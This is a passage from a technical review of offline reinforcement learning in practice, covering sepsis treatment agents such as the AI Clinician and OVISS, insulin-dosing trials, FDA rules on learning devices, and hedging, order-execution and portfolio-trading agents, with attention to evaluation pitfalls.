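Rare treatments cause a different error. Suppose the sickest patients have a 40% risk of death whatever dose they receive, and doctors gave an unusual dose to only five of them. There is an 8% chance that all five survive. With ten such doses, there is a 55% chance that at least one has no recorded deaths. The learning algorithm picks the treatment with the highest estimate, so it will choose that dose over the common one, which has thousands of patients and a recorded death rate of 40%.

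Gottesman and colleagues saw a similar problem in practice, where their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the data contained plenty of evidence of bad outcomes with treatment and almost none about outcomes without it. The algorithm therefore favoured the option doctors had rarely tried. A doctor would recognise this advice as dangerous, but the training data contained no evidence against it.

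Another odd policy appeared when an agent could decide only whether to put a patient on a ventilator. It chose ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. The agent had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only care it could give. When it could also choose fluids and vasopressors, the overuse disappeared.

The AI Clinician had some protection against recommending rare treatments because it ignored the rarest transitions. In 513 of its 750 states, more than 5% of the patients in the training data had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237 states, at most 5% had. The average state contains about 260 steps, so some of those recommendations may be based on 13 steps or fewer.

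### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found in the original results that a policy of giving no patient fluids or vasopressors usually scored higher than the doctors. They argued that importance sampling can leave hard cases out of a policy's score. When a very sick patient dies despite good treatment, the death lowers the doctors' score. If the policy would have treated the patient differently, the case gets almost no weight, so the policy's score hardly changes.

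Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system from the records of 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, using one-hour steps. They showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their agent recommended no treatment. They attributed this partly to the reward, which counted only survival and included nothing for correcting low blood pressure.

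The AI Clinician's developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They called their system a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. They objected that the rebuilt agent was a different model trained on a small part of the data, and that a single patient proved nothing. The doctors treating that patient had also tolerated the low blood pressure for more than ten hours, which suggested unusual circumstances.

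They had a stronger argument about the reward. Clinical trials had found no difference in deaths between higher and lower blood-pressure targets, and some treatments improve short-term measurements but reduce long-term survival. An agent rewarded for normal blood pressure might learn to give large volumes of fluid that later damage the organs. Rewarding survival avoids that form of reward hacking, but the agent then gets feedback only once for up to 18 decisions.

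The developers said that importance sampling had scored the policy of never treating only on patients who needed no treatment, who were the healthiest. The AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way, because it recommended vasopressors more often than doctors did. This answers the charge that it scored well by doing nothing. But the developers' explanation also means that the method can rank an obviously bad policy above the doctors when the patients whose treatment matched that policy are unusual. The patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's recommendations could be unusual in some other way.

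The developers also tested their model of how patients change by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. Of these, 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% in the records. The match shows that the model reproduces what happened under the treatments doctors chose. It is weak evidence of what would happen under other treatments, because a model with the confounding in the table above would also reproduce the overall death rate perfectly.

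Researchers also disagreed about whether anyone could tell why the AI Clinician chose a dose. Komorowski and colleagues had called its decisions interpretable because the variables that best predicted when it would give a drug made medical sense. Jeter and colleagues objected that a ranking of variables across all patients does not explain the dose for any one of them. The developers agreed that their analysis did not explain doses for individual patients.

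### Measurements that already include the treatment

Four-hour steps can also obscure cause and effect. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 50 at eight o'clock, when a doctor starts a vasopressor. The pressure stays at 50 until nine, then is 75 until noon. The average from eight to noon is 69, above the usual minimum of 65, so the record for that step shows a patient with acceptable blood pressure receiving a vasopressor. Jeter and colleagues warned that the AI Clinician could learn from such steps that patients with normal blood pressure need the drug.

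The way researchers index their data can cause the same kind of error. If a step's measurements and treatment have the same index, the agent learns to choose a treatment using measurements that the treatment has already changed. At the bedside, an agent choosing a dose at noon for the next four hours has only the measurements from before noon. Researchers can correct this by shifting the data by one step, so that the treatment from noon to four is paired with the measurements from eight to noon.

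Off-policy evaluation can easily miss the mistake, because the test records usually contain it too. A policy can then score well by using information it will not have once deployed. The AI Clinician's developers acknowledged a similar problem with laboratory results, which the records list under the time the blood sample was taken. The agent could therefore use a result that the doctor was still waiting for.

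Because of the one-step shift, the measurements can be several hours old when the drug is given. Shorter steps reduce this delay, and Sun, in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, got the best overall results with steps of one or two hours. However, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* warns that any fixed schedule can produce policies that perform poorly when real decisions come at irregular times.

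### OVISS: when to start vasopressin

A narrower question places fewer demands on the data. The OVISS study, which Kalimouttou and colleagues published in 2025, trained an agent to decide only when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor that doctors often add when norepinephrine, the usual one, is not enough. The study covered more than 14,000 patients with septic shock, the form of sepsis in which blood pressure stays dangerously low. It estimated that following the agent's timing would have reduced the odds of death by 19% (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 30% of patients would otherwise die, that reduction would lower the death rate to about 26%.

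In *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians on reading such research, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) credit the study with testing the agent on three outside datasets and checking how the results changed under different assumptions. Their main concern is confounding. The data left out the timing and choice of antibiotics, whether doctors had controlled the source of infection, and the use of other vasopressors. All of these can affect both when a patient gets vasopressin and whether the patient survives.

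The study's E-value measures how strong a missing factor would have to be to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio R above 1, it is

E = R + √( R(R − 1) )

When deaths are common, statisticians approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio. Here that is 0.9, and inverting it to get a number above 1 gives R = 1.11 and E = 1.46. An unrecorded factor that raised both the chance of receiving vasopressin as recommended and the chance of survival by 46% could account for the entire benefit. A factor that raised both by about 27% would be enough to move the confidence interval to include no effect. Prompt antibiotics could plausibly have an effect of that size on survival, though it is less clear whether patients who receive them also tend to receive vasopressin early.

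The reward is another weakness. The agent lost 20 points when a patient died and gained 1 point whenever the norepinephrine dose fell. Murray and colleagues warn that these gains could add up to more than the penalty for death. Ignoring discounting, the agent would have earned a positive total for a patient whose dose fell 21 times before death. They suggest repeating the analysis with a death penalty too large for the smaller rewards to outweigh.

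The study also compared the agent with simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose passes 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Murray and colleagues think these rules start treatment too late to be relevant, because guidelines suggest that some doctors start at 0.25. Outperforming them is therefore weak evidence that the agent outperforms good practice.

Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs have not established that these drugs reduce deaths. Their combined relative risk of death was 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04. The benefit projected in OVISS could still be real, because those trials tested the drugs and not the agent's timing. Some earlier analyses also suggest that the benefit depends on when treatment starts and which patients receive it. But no reported study has yet used the agent to guide a patient's treatment, so its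 projected benefit remains a hypothesis to test in a trial.

### Moving to another hospital

A policy learned in one hospital may depend on that hospital's patients, equipment or habits. The AI Clinician's test on 128 other units addressed this better than most early studies, but the team had to exclude 331 of the 459 available units because their records of fluids and vasopressors were too sparse. They also found more than 10,000 different free-text labels for norepinephrine. A hospital that wanted to use the policy would have to solve the same problems in its own records in real time.

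Jeter and colleagues noticed that the relationship between doses and deaths differed between the two sets of records. In Boston, patients who received 1.2 litres less fluid than the AI Clinician recommended had nearly twice the death rate. In the other hospitals, the same shortfall made no visible difference. The developers replied that the Boston test group was much smaller and its results noisier, and that doctors were uncertain whether restricting fluids does harm. They also objected that the comparison averages the dose gap over a patient's whole record, so somebody who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counts as a perfect match.

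OVISS used three outside datasets, which reduces the risk that its agent learned quirks of a single hospital. But Murray and colleagues doubt that researchers can reliably identify septic shock in two of those datasets. Small changes in how a study defines the start of sepsis can noticeably change which patients it includes.

External records also don't correct for confounding that all hospitals share. Doctors everywhere give more treatment to sicker patients, so an agent that wrongly attributes the effects of severe illness to treatment may find the same pattern in every hospital's records. Agreement between hospitals is good evidence that a pattern is real, but much weaker evidence that changing treatment would change outcomes.

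### What doctors do with the advice

Komorowski and colleagues intended the AI Clinician to suggest treatments to doctors, who would make the final decision. Its effect on patients therefore depends on how doctors respond to its advice. To study this, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues rebuilt the system from newer records and showed its advice to 24 intensive care clinicians (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 2023). Each clinician thought aloud while making decisions about four real patients from the records. The researchers chose moments when the system's advice differed from what most doctors had done.

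The clinicians responded to the advice in four ways. Some ignored it throughout, and others relied on at least part of it in every decision. A third group accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. The rest negotiated, for example by following the advice on fluids but delaying the vasopressor. Off-policy evaluation estimates what happens when somebody follows the whole policy, so its estimates don't cover doctors who follow only part of the advice.

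The clinicians also saw explanations, such as a chart of the measurements that had most influenced how the system classified the patient. With that chart, they rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale, but they did not follow it noticeably more or less often. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, from no advice to the most detailed display, so familiarity may explain part of the higher ratings.

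*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that measured whether advice improved the decisions themselves. The experiment used a simpler system that finds the 100 most similar moments in past records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. It scored 2.97 points above the doctors when evaluated by weighted importance sampling on 6,928 patients. Its advantage was significantly smaller in two kinds of complex case, those with abnormal results in many organ systems and those where very different treatments all looked reasonable. In both kinds, its estimated score was below the doctors', though not by a statistically significant margin. Very severe illness alone did not have this effect.

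The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians written descriptions of complex cases. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment without seeing the system's advice. The table shows how often the physicians chose a treatment with the top rating, and how often they would have done so by always following the advice.

| What the physician saw | Chose a top-rated treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
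|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose much better treatments than the system recommended. When the advice was poor, many chose a similar treatment, such as the recommended amount of fluid with a different vasopressor plan, and these choices were often good. Some reported that disagreeing with the system made them think harder about the patient. But physicians who saw a recommendation also chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase was about as large when the advice was poor.

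The improvement over no advice, from 47.1% to 56.3%, was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that the system helps. It gives better evidence about how to present advice, because a single recommendation did significantly better than a list of options to avoid. Several participants found the lists confusing or wanted to know what to do, although a less direct format might have been expected to protect doctors' judgement.

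The experiment also shows why a retrospective score is a poor guide to a system's effect in use. The score is calculated as if doctors followed every recommendation. Doing so in these cases would have made decisions considerably worse, but physicians who saw the recommendations did at least as well as those who didn't. The score could overstate the benefit of another system if doctors ignored that system's best advice and accepted its worst.

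### Evidence from the bedside

All of these studies used old records or written cases, so they did not affect any patient's treatment. In 2023, Sivaraman and colleagues noted that researchers had not yet tested the AI Clinician prospectively, by using it on current patients and tracking their outcomes. In a 2026 paper, they described earlier evaluations of sepsis treatment systems as testing either the advice alone or whether clinicians accepted it, regardless of its quality; neither kind of study can show that a system reduces deaths.

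Komorowski and colleagues called for clinical trials with real-time data. A trial randomly assigns patients to treatment with or without the system, so unrecorded differences between the groups even out and no importance weights are needed. If the benefit is modest, the trial needs many patients. A common rule of thumb for the number in each group is 16p(1 − p)/d², where p is the average death rate and d is the difference to be detected. To detect a fall in the death rate from 20% to 18%, the trial would need about 6,200 patients in each group, or more than 12,000 altogether.

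That is fewer than the 17,083 Boston admissions used to develop the AI Clinician, but the trial would need new patients whose doctors and hospital had agreed to take part. The policy would also have to stay fixed until the trial ended. If the developers retrained it halfway through, the results would reflect a mixture of two policies.

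## Insulin dosing: a simulated trial and trials in patients

A sepsis trial needs thousands of patients because each one contributes a single outcome, survival or death. Researchers can measure much more from each patient in an insulin dosing trial. Insulin is the hormone that lowers blood glucose. People with type 1 diabetes make almost none of it, and many people with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies respond poorly to it, eventually need injections. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages blood vessels and nerves over the years, while too much can cause a coma within hours.

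A sensor under the skin can measure glucose every few minutes, so the effect of a dose is visible the same day. Doctors usually aim for 3.9 to 10 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and the share of time a patient spends in that range is a simple score. Dosing is still difficult because injected insulin acts slowly, meals and exercise change glucose in the meantime, and the same dose affects people differently.

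Researchers can test insulin-dosing agents in the UVA/Padova simulator, which contains 300 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. According to *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), its equations model how the body regulates glucose and absorbs meals and injected insulin, and how the glucose sensor and pump behave. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts tests in the simulator in place of animal studies before a human trial. An agent can make its worst mistakes on virtual patients, but good results there don't show that it is safe for real ones.

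### How grouping records can reverse cause and effect

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Thomas Frost, Hrisheekesh Vaidya and Steve Harris, November 2026) uses the simulator to test a common practice in research on hospital records. Doctors and nurses act at irregular times, but researchers usually put the data on a regular schedule before training. They often use temporal binning, which divides the data into equal time steps and averages the values in each, as with the AI Clinician's four-hour steps.

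Suppose a patient in intensive care is receiving 2 units of insulin an hour, and the patient's glucose averages 7 mmol/L between four and eight in the morning. Hourly readings from eight to eleven are 7, 16, 13 and 8, and a nurse doubles the infusion at 9:14, after the reading of 16. Over the four-hour step from eight to noon, glucose averages 11 and the infusion averages 3.4 units an hour.

Some researchers pair each treatment with measurements from the previous time step to avoid the indexing error found in sepsis studies. If a nurse gives more insulin because a patient's glucose has risen from a normal 7 to 11, the binned record then shows the patient receiving more insulin at 7, followed by a rise to 11. The high reading that prompted the extra insulin looks like a result of it.

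Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens in the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions at a Boston hospital. They looked for pairs of glucose readings and insulin changes in which staff increased insulin after a high reading or reduced it after a low one. Even with one-hour steps, binning reversed the order of the reading and the insulin change in more than 70% of these pairs, and wider steps reversed more.

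The share is so high because staff respond quickly, with a median delay of 14 minutes after a high reading. If the reading is equally likely to come at any minute, a response 14 minutes later falls in the same one-hour step about 77% of the time and in the same four-hour step about 94% of the time. Averaging also hid many dangerously high and low readings.

### The simulated trial

To find out whether such records produce worse agents, Frost and colleagues used 30 of the virtual patients: ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. They used 18 for training, six to decide when to stop training and six for the final test. They also changed the simulator so that an agent could adjust the insulin infusion only at random intervals, from ten minutes to two hours long.

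A policy trained with PPO stood in for a competent but imperfect clinician and generated ten million steps of records. The team prepared these records in four ways:

- Raw records keep the actual duration of each decision.
- Ten-minute records split each decision into separate ten-minute ones, so a dose held for an hour becomes six decisions.
- Two-hour records average the measurements and doses in each two-hour step.
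- Four-hour records do the same for each four-hour step.

Learning from raw records requires a small change to the usual update. If a dose runs for k ten-minute steps, the learning target is

r + γᵏ V(s′)

where r is the discounted reward collected while the dose runs and V(s′) is the value of the patient's state at the next decision. With γ = 0.99, later rewards count for 0.99 of their value after a ten-minute dose and 0.89 after a two-hour one.

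The team compared three model-free offline algorithms. Behavioural cloning imitates the recorded doses. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of doses that the records don't support, and implicit Q-learning avoids estimating the value of unrecorded doses. The team trained each combination of algorithm and records 50 times, with a different seed each time.

Both forms of Q-learning did best with raw records and clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. Their scores were progressively lower with ten-minute records, two-hour steps and four-hour steps. Every agent trained on four-hour steps did worse than the clinician whose records it learned from, and up to 60% worse than agents trained on raw records. When behavioural cloning used two-hour or four-hour steps, nearly every test episode ended early because the patient's glucose fell below 0.6 mmol/L or rose above 33.3.

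The ten-minute records contain no averages, but they misrepresent how often an agent can correct its dose. An agent trained on them may choose a strong dose as if it could change it ten minutes later, when the dose will run for two hours. These agents also did worse than expected even when they could act every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that small errors accumulate, because a two-hour infusion becomes twelve decisions instead of one.

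Off-policy evaluation did not reveal the damage from binning. The team used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a network on past records to predict a new policy's return. Its predictions were reasonably accurate with raw and ten-minute records. With two-hour and four-hour steps, the agents at best matched the clinician, but the predicted returns were 1.5 to 3 times as high as those the agents achieved. As with the indexing error, the evaluation records contained the same distortions as the training records.

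The 60% loss may not carry over to real hospitals. In the simulation, the time between decisions was random, whereas real staff act sooner when a patient deteriorates. The agents also had only a few measurements, which may have made them more sensitive to averaging, and the team did not test model-based methods such as the AI Clinician's. The finding about evaluation is better supported, because the simulator let the team compare each prediction with how the policy then performed, which sepsis researchers have been unable to do.

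### Three human trials among fifty studies

Frost and colleagues also reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare, published between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 45 relied on past records alone, two used simulated patients and three included a prospective human trial. The three trials tested agents on 36 patients in total.

This section leaves out some human trials of reinforcement learning. For example, *Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises* (Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that adjusts insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes.

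Two of the three trials did not involve insulin. In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested deep, model-free policies in four patients with electrodes implanted in their brains. The policies adjusted the strength of the stimulation according to brain signals. Between monthly clinic visits, the team retrained the policies on all the data collected so far and used off-policy evaluation to choose which to test next. The policies controlled symptoms as well as constant stimulation did and used significantly less energy.

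In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 men recovering from prostate surgery an app that used Q-learning to adjust their exercises and drinking habits. Clinicians reviewed the app's advice when its confidence was low. Over three months, the median number of leaks fell from seven a day to four. But the trial had no control group, and this kind of incontinence often improves within a year, so some or all of the improvement may have been natural recovery.

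### The insulin trial

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested a deep, model-based system called RL-DITR at a hospital in Shanghai. It works as follows:

1. A network called the patient model learns from hospital records to predict how a patient's glucose will respond to insulin. The team had records from 12,981 patients and divided each day into seven periods.
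2. A policy network practises on the patient model and earns more reward the better it controls glucose. A reading below 3.9 mmol/L earns the lowest reward, −1.
3. The policy also learns to imitate the doses that physicians gave, which keeps it close to normal practice.
4. In use, the system compares possible dosing plans for the next day and recommends the one with the highest predicted return.

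The patient model's glucose predictions were off by 2.1 to 2.3 mmol/L on average, more than a third of the width of the target range. Wang and colleagues therefore had good reason to test the system in stages. On the records of 40 past patients, its doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians and 0.95 for senior ones. This test did not measure whether patients did better.

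In the trial, 16 hospital patients followed the system's dosing for up to five days. A physician checked the dose twice a day and could reject it, but accepted 90.2% of recommendations. The trial had no control group, so the table compares the same patients at the beginning and end of the trial.

| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose | 11.1 mmol/L | 8.6 mmol/L |
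| Time between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 13.9 mmol/L | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The improvement is large, but these patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control and ate standard meals there. When Wang and colleagues calculated how many patients they needed, they assumed that ordinary dose adjustment by physicians lowers average glucose by 2.5 mmol/L. The system achieved the same reduction. The trial therefore shows that the system can work on a supervised ward, but not that it does better than physicians.

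None of the 16 patients had a severe episode of low glucose, but the true rate could be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. If 1% of patients would have such an episode, there would be an 85% chance of seeing none in a trial of this size. A larger trial could lower the 17% limit, but the result would apply only to the system used with physicians who can reject its advice.

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a later randomised trial with a much stronger design. It assigned 149 patients in three Chinese hospitals to insulin doses from either an AI system or senior physicians. Patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% in the physician group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 percentage points worse to 8.0 points better for the AI group. This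 met the trial's standard for non-inferiority, which allowed the AI system to be up to 6 points worse.

Ying and colleagues do not describe their system as reinforcement learning, so the trial is evidence for computer-assisted dosing in general. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026), a review of randomised trials, warns that the label "AI-assisted" covers many methods.

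Neither group had a severe episode of low glucose, but with 75 patients in the AI group, the true rate there could still be as high as 4% by the rule of three. Physicians accepted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations. This could mean that the advice was nearly always good or that physicians had stopped checking it closely.

### Frozen policies, learning policies and the FDA

In the United States, software that chooses insulin doses for patients generally counts as a medical device, so the FDA has to authorise it before sale. The authorisation covers the version the agency reviewed. If the manufacturer freezes the policy, the FDA regulates it much like a conventional controller. The manufacturer must make a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining the policy would normally count as such a change.

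A policy that keeps learning soon differs from the one the FDA reviewed, but a 2022 law lets the agency approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer must use the plan to describe the intended changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their risks. It can then make those changes without a new submission, but changes outside the plan still need one. The guidance covers automatic updates and versions that differ between hospitals or patients, so US rules do not ban continual learning.

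For insulin dosing, a plan might let a company retrain its policy every month and release the new version only if it passes fixed tests on virtual patients. Learning separately from each user would be much harder to control, because 10,000 users would soon have 10,000 policies, and nobody could run a human trial of each one before it set a dose.

A frozen policy can become outdated as patients and medical technology change. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* reports clinical trials of agents that keep learning in health apps, but an unwanted notification from an app does far less harm than too much insulin from a pump.

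No cleared insulin-dosing product appears to use deep reinforcement learning, though the evidence is indirect. *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for insulin dosing as an emerging research tool, not an established part of routine automated delivery. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (2026), a review of systems that don't require users to enter meals, includes a reinforcement learning controller tested on virtual patients. Manufacturers do not always publish how they trained their software, so these reviews cannot rule out an exception.

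Most automated pumps on the market use conventional methods such as model predictive control. Some also adapt to their users. The iLet, which the FDA cleared in 2023, starts with only the user's body weight and then adjusts its doses, but it follows a fixed procedure that the agency could examine in advance.

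## Trading and hedging agents in financial markets

The equations that describe markets are less well established than those behind the virtual patients used for insulin dosing. How well a simulator can replace a real market depends on the task. Hedging, or offsetting the risk of a contract, is the easiest to simulate because one bank's hedging trades usually have little effect on prices. Executing a large order is harder because the agent's own trades move the price. Choosing a portfolio is the hardest because the simulator would have to reproduce whatever makes some shares do better than others.

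The table shows how three recent studies, all discussed below, set up these tasks.

| Task | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging an option | Prices of the index and two options, current holdings, time left on each option | How much of the index and of the second option to hold until the next day | Profit, minus a penalty proportional to its square |
| Executing an order | Time, amount bought so far, best selling price, amounts waiting at the best buying and selling prices | Buy none, half or all of what is on offer at the best price | Amount saved compared with the starting price, minus a penalty for anything left unbought |
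| Choosing a portfolio | 20 days of data on each of 103 shares | The share of the money to put in each | Return after costs, minus the return of an equal-weight portfolio |

### Deep hedging

A call option gives its owner the right to buy something at a fixed price on a fixed date. Suppose a bank sells an option to buy a share for 100 in a month's time. If the share is worth 110 on that date, the bank owes the owner 10. To offset this risk, the bank holds some of the shares. The Black–Scholes model of 1973 gives the number of shares to hold for each option sold, called delta. If delta is 0.5, the option's price moves by about 0.50 when the share moves by 1, so the bank holds half a share. Delta changes with the share price, so the bank has to keep trading. In the model, trading is continuous and free, and the hedge removes all the risk. Real trades cost money, so a bank has to balance the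 cost of trading against the risk that remains.

In *Deep Hedging*, Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to strike this balance:

1. A simulator generates a large number of price paths.
2. At each date, a network chooses how much to hold, given the market data and its previous holding.
3. At the end of each path, the program adds up the option's payoff, the gains and losses on the hedge, and the trading costs.
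4. It calculates a measure of risk over many paths, such as the average of the worst 1% of results, and adjusts the networks to reduce it.

*Deep Hedging* tested its method on 30 days of simulated trading in the Heston model, where volatility (how much prices fluctuate) varies at random. With no trading costs, a network trained to minimize its average loss over the worst half of outcomes chose almost the same hedges as the model's formulas give. Training on the worst 1% instead produced smaller extreme losses but a worse average result. A bank that judged its risk by that 1% would need to charge 3.49 for an option with a standard price of 1.69.

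Some researchers say that deep hedging is not reinforcement learning, because it has no value function and no exploration. *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?* (Godin, 2026) replies that the field is defined by the problem it addresses, not by the algorithm used. Godin also explains that the method needs no exploration if the hedger's trades do not affect prices. A single price path then shows what every possible hedge would have earned, whereas a hospital record shows the outcome of only the treatment that the patient received.

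### Hedging at real prices

Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi (2026), in *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a PPO policy in simulation and tested it on S&P 500 options using prices from 2019 to 2022. For training, they fitted the Heston model to each trading day of 2018 and generated 360,000 episodes. The policy could trade the index and a second, longer-dated option, which helps because the option's price also responds to volatility. The table gives the standard deviation of profit over 60 trading days as a percentage of the index's starting value, where lower is better.

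| Period | Hedging with the index only | Standard hedge with both | PPO with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 2020 | 2.18 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| 2021 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 2022 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Whole period | 1.17 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

PPO's overall lead over the standard hedge comes mainly from the pandemic crash of 2020, and PPO did worse in 2021 and 2022. The test's 1,193 episodes fall into only 15 separate periods, and options in the same period share the same index movements. With so few independent observations, the differences in average profit were not statistically significant.

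The standard hedge also ignores trading costs, which makes it an easy baseline. In *Deep Hedging Under Realistic Market Frictions*, Kumar (2026) compared three neural hedges of Bitcoin options with older methods designed for such costs. The best method was a no-trade band, which trades only when the holding is too far from delta. It traded about an eighth as often as hourly delta hedging and saved $1.79 per episode. The neural hedges did worse than every older method on every measure. But they had trained on fewer than 40 days of prices, and Kumar did not give them their current holding as an input. Buehler and colleagues had found that a network needs this input when trading costs money, so the result is weak evidence against deep hedging in general.

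Developers can train agents on real prices instead of simulated ones. Mikkilä and Kanniainen (2023) found that this produced better hedges. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (Zernikov, 2026) followed their design, using TD3 to train an agent for each year from 2015 to 2023 on data from earlier years only. The agent hedged a purchased call option by shorting the index, usually with a smaller position than the Black–Scholes hedge. The smaller position often works because volatility tends to rise when the index falls, which supports the option's price.

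The agent earned significantly more reward than Black–Scholes in five of the nine years and significantly less in 2022. The index fell by about 20% that year, and volatility did little to support option prices. On days when the index and the option both fell, the agent's hedge recovered 92% of the average loss, compared with 101% for Black–Scholes. Traders call such a change in price behaviour a regime change, a form of distribution shift. An agent trained on earlier years cannot learn to handle a regime absent from those years.

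### Executing a large order

A pension fund that wants a million shares cannot buy them all at the current price, because only a few are on offer at that price. Its purchases push the price up, an effect called market impact. Buying slowly reduces the impact but gives the price more time to move for other reasons. Traders measure the total cost by implementation shortfall, the amount paid minus what the shares would have cost at the starting price. If the price starts at $50.00 and the fund pays $50.05 on average, the shortfall on a million shares is $50,000.

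Past prices do not show how the market would have responded to an order that nobody placed. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (Espana, Hafsi and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains its agent in a simulated order book, the list of offers to buy and sell at each price. The rate at which simulated traders add, cancel and fill orders depends on how many are already waiting. When the agent buys everything offered at the best price, the market price immediately rises by about 0.8 ticks on average (a tick is the smallest possible price step), then tends to fall back.

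The agent had ten minutes to buy 25 units of a share and could act every 25 seconds. It learned by double deep Q-learning over about 500,000 episodes. In 20,000 test episodes, its shortfall averaged 1.04 ticks per unit, compared with 1.46 for spreading the purchases evenly and 1.37 for the best of four other simple rules.

These tests used the same simulator as the training, with settings based on one French telecoms share between 2010 and 2012. A policy that waits for the price to fall back will save money only if real prices behave as they do in the simulator. The agents in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025) also beat standard strategies, including in a market with another strategic trader, but again only in simulation.

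The review *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) warns that a policy with a better average shortfall may still be unacceptable if it occasionally fails to complete an order meant to reduce risk. Espana and colleagues' agent left nine of its 20,000 orders unfinished. At that rate, a trading desk with 1,000 such orders a day would leave one unfinished about every two days. The review therefore calls for hard controls on completion, credit and price, which would act much like a safety filter.

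### Choosing a portfolio

Portfolio agents usually train directly on past prices. Many researchers use FinRL, an open-source library of market environments and learning algorithms. *FinRL Contests* (2025) describes three competitions held from 2023 to 2025 to make results comparable, because the field still had no widely accepted benchmark.

Ready-made environments also have built-in assumptions. According to *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026), many earlier studies ignored market impact, the effect of an agent's own orders on prices. This let agents trade unrealistically often and inflated their results in backtests (tests on past data). The paper adds market impact to FinRL's environments, partly through the square-root law, under which an order four times as large moves the price twice as far. A strategy that makes money with a million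 dollars may therefore lose money with a billion, because its larger orders move prices further against it.

*Beyond Model Capacity* (Lin, Yeh and Kao, 2026) reports an unusually thorough test. The researchers trained 100 PPO agents on 2016 to 2021 prices for 103 Taiwanese shares, then tested them on January 2025 to July 2026. Each agent held 15 shares at a time and could change them daily. The table gives returns after trading costs over the whole test period.

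| Strategy | Return |
|---|---|
| Buy all 103 shares in equal amounts and hold them | 240% |
| PPO agents (median of 100) | 190% |
| 15 random shares, changed about as often as PPO's (median of 200) | 189% |
| The 15 shares that rose most over the previous 60 days | 308% |

Only 29 of the 100 agents beat buying and holding. All the returns are high because the market rose strongly and the data left out companies that had dropped out of the market. The PPO agents had no significant advantage over random choice.

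The last rule in the table, momentum, used information that the agents also received. When Lin and colleagues trained the same network to imitate it, 25 of 32 runs beat buying and holding. The network could therefore represent a profitable policy, but PPO did not find one. Momentum may not be profitable in other periods, since the researchers chose the rule knowing that it had worked in this one.

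Trading agents are hard to deploy partly because the useful signal in share prices is tiny. The agents' chosen shares beat the average share by 0.015% a day, but their trades cost 0.028% a day. The correlation between an agent's ranking of the shares and the shares' actual returns averaged 0.0043. Chance alone produces correlations of around 0.10 on any one day, so it would take more than eight years of daily data to distinguish 0.0043 from zero. The market's behaviour could easily change in that time.

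The results also varied enormously between training runs. Five runs with the same seed differed by up to 390 percentage points in the test.

### The best of 100 strategies with no skill

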